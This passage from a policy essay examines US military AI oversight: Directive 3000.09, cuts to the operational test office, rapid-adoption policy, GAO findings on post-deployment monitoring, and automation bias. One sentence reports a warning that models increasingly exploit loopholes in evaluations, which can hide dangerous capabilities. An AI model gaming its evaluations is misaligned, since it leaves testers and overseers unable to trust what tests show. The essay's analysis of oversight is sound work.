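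Adding a second reviewer also means that more correct recommendations are rejected. If two analysts each wrongly reject 4% of them, independently, and either can veto, the pair will reject nearly 8%. Two people who consult the same outdated record will make the same mistake even if they work separately, so the second reviewer needs to use a different source as well as work apart from the first.

### What the weapons directive covers

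US policy does not require any of these remedies by name. It comes closest in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts, and for new tests after changes to the system. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and their training must cover the system's limits.

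The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or how often operators must catch the machine's mistakes. A weapon could meet its requirements without any test in which the machine presents operators with a wrong target and testers count how many fire on it.

The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets with no further human decision, provided senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Defence officials sometimes describe it as stricter than this. One told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to Breaking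 Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Congress's defence act for 2026 addresses notification of such waivers (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, in the policy database AGORA).

Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the directive, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven, for example, recommends a target, and somebody then fires a separate missile at it. Software on a missile launcher that points out possible targets to the launcher's operator is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive applies. It probably would not apply if the same software pointed out the same targets to an analyst in a command post, even though the analyst may be just as likely to accept a wrong one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says treating the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition. Other rules still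 cover Maven, including the law of war and the department's general requirements for testing what it buys, but they are less specific about the people who use the software.

A revision of the directive could change this. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite, asking how the department would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. On 24 July the update was still pending, according to an analysis by the law and policy site Just Security, which argued for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the department does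 not appear to have published a new version since.

### The office that checks the tests

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own purchases. The office doesn't buy weapons, so it has less reason than the buyers to want them to pass. The services still run the trials, but the office approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, assesses the results, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress.

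In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half and gave it seven days to do it, according to the article in War on the Rocks. He said a review had found redundant work that no law required. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its list. The services buying those programmes may still test them, and some may have needed little outside attention. But testing how people rely on a system takes more planning than testing whether it works, and a service under pressure to field a system quickly has little reason to test reliance voluntarily.

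The article also criticizes the office for not adapting its methods to general-purpose models, which do many different jobs and change every few months. More staff alone would not have fixed that. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department's test policies did not fully follow good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and asking users for feedback at every stage. It made 13 recommendations (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025)). User feedback would help expose awkward displays, but people who rely too much on a machine are unlikely to report that they do.

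### Thirty days

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. It required the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, and it set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. Most of the guidance on testing AI is department policy rather than law, so the board can waive most of it.

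Hegseth gave the reasoning in a speech that month, saying that military AI would be a race and that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A September memorandum on drone defences applies the same idea. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and officials should give interim approval when tests indicate a manageable risk. That is sensible for a base already under drone attack. The memorandum also requires offices to reuse each other's test results, which saves time and is mostly harmless for results about the equipment itself. Results about how one unit's operators relied on the equipment are less likely to hold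 for another unit.

The critics in War on the Rocks call the removal of many barriers long overdue, and note that just certifying software as secure enough for a government network could take 12 to 18 months. But they argue that the department removed the barriers without building the capacity to evaluate the software it now lets in. The department relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. In May 2026 it went from authorising one company's models on its most secret networks to authorising eight companies' models, without a matching increase in the staff who assess them. The June memorandum lists assurance, meaning confidence that a model is reliable and controllable, as one of its four main aims, but doesn't make any office responsible for it or include funding.

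The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is also relevant to testing. In January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order leaves the department to decide more of the questions about which uses are suitable, which makes its own testing more important.

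A 30-day deadline is too short for the trial with hidden errors described earlier, which needs several weeks of familiarisation before the 40 shifts of measurement. Automated tests can't replace that trial. A new department-wide instruction ties operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and release software (ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*). This could let engineers run every new version of a detector against the same 10,000 pictures overnight, which would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't show whether an analyst accepts the detector's wrong labels.

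Is it better to wait? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff misidentifies 10 targets a month, and that a new tool has a 70% chance of cutting this to 6 and a 30% chance of raising it to 20 because people rely on it badly.

| Policy | Expected misidentifications in a year |
|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 120 |
| Use it now and never measure the result | 122 |
| Test it for three months, then use it only if it helps | 95 |
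| Use it now, measure for three months, then drop it if it harms | 95 |

On these numbers, measuring the tool before fielding it and measuring it afterwards give almost the same result, and not measuring it at all gives a worse one. If the tool were more likely to help, using it at once would be the better choice. Hegseth's argument about delay is therefore a reasonable argument for fielding quickly and monitoring closely, but not for skipping the measurement.

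Measurement may work less well in war than in a trial, because a unit often never learns what it hit. Testing beforehand has also become less dependable for general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Both problems make monitoring after fielding more important.

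### Who is watching afterwards?

GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that such monitoring is far from certain. The report examines what the department calls Responsible AI, a set of principles and six tenets that include real-time monitoring. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 of them, including software that recognises targets or supports tactical decisions. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

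Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so these answers can't show how common the problem is across the department. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That may be the most reassuring answer in the survey, because a team that has found no risks in a targeting tool may not have looked carefully enough.

The tenets come from a memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, stressed that it is not a department instruction. By February, the office responsible for carrying out the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. It did not expect to fill the others because the department was restructuring its parent office. In April, 29 of the 64 planned tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate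 the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The GAO recommended that the department settle the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

Even with a full staff, Responsible AI might not do much about over-reliance. According to the GAO, the department's 2022 plan described Responsible AI as a way to foster trust, to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. DARPA had a similar aim for its dogfighting programme. Building trust helps only if people trust the system too little. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology came closer to the right aim when he told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should *not* hand a decision to a machine.

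Monitoring also requires somebody to find out which strikes were mistakes, and the department has been losing the capacity to do that. In a report of 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) assessed how well the department was carrying out its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, a 2022 programme for preventing and responding to civilian casualties. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the report found that the department had made progress until 2025, for example by setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but that officials had since been shutting down parts of the plan, although Hegseth had announced no decision to do so.

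A database that tracks civilian harm was among the things that lost funding. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that, on the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Such a database could help with that. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that defunding the programme broke the law (Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*), and Just Security reached a similar view from the report itself.

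The records are relevant to over-reliance because analysts and evaluators both need to know which recommendations turned out to be wrong. The inspector general was not studying AI, though, and the findings do not show that anyone trusted Maven too much.

### What other countries have agreed to

International texts mention automation bias more directly than American testing rules do. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. According to Kahn and colleagues, provision G asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, so it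 applies to the analyst in the command post, whom Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

The weakness of provision G is that a state can satisfy it with a lecture, because it does not require the state to check whether its training worked. After instruction about automation bias, Skitka's crews made fewer commission errors but still overlooked what the machine had missed.

A draft from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons goes a little further. The May 2025 text would have states take measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". "Detect" is the most important verb, because an army can't detect the bias without measuring how its people respond to wrong advice. But because of the "or", a state could claim to mitigate the bias without ever having looked for it. The draft also would not apply to software whose recommendations a person has to approve,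 since the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

The group that drafted the text was due to report to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. States there decide by consensus, so one state's objection can keep any provision out of an agreement.
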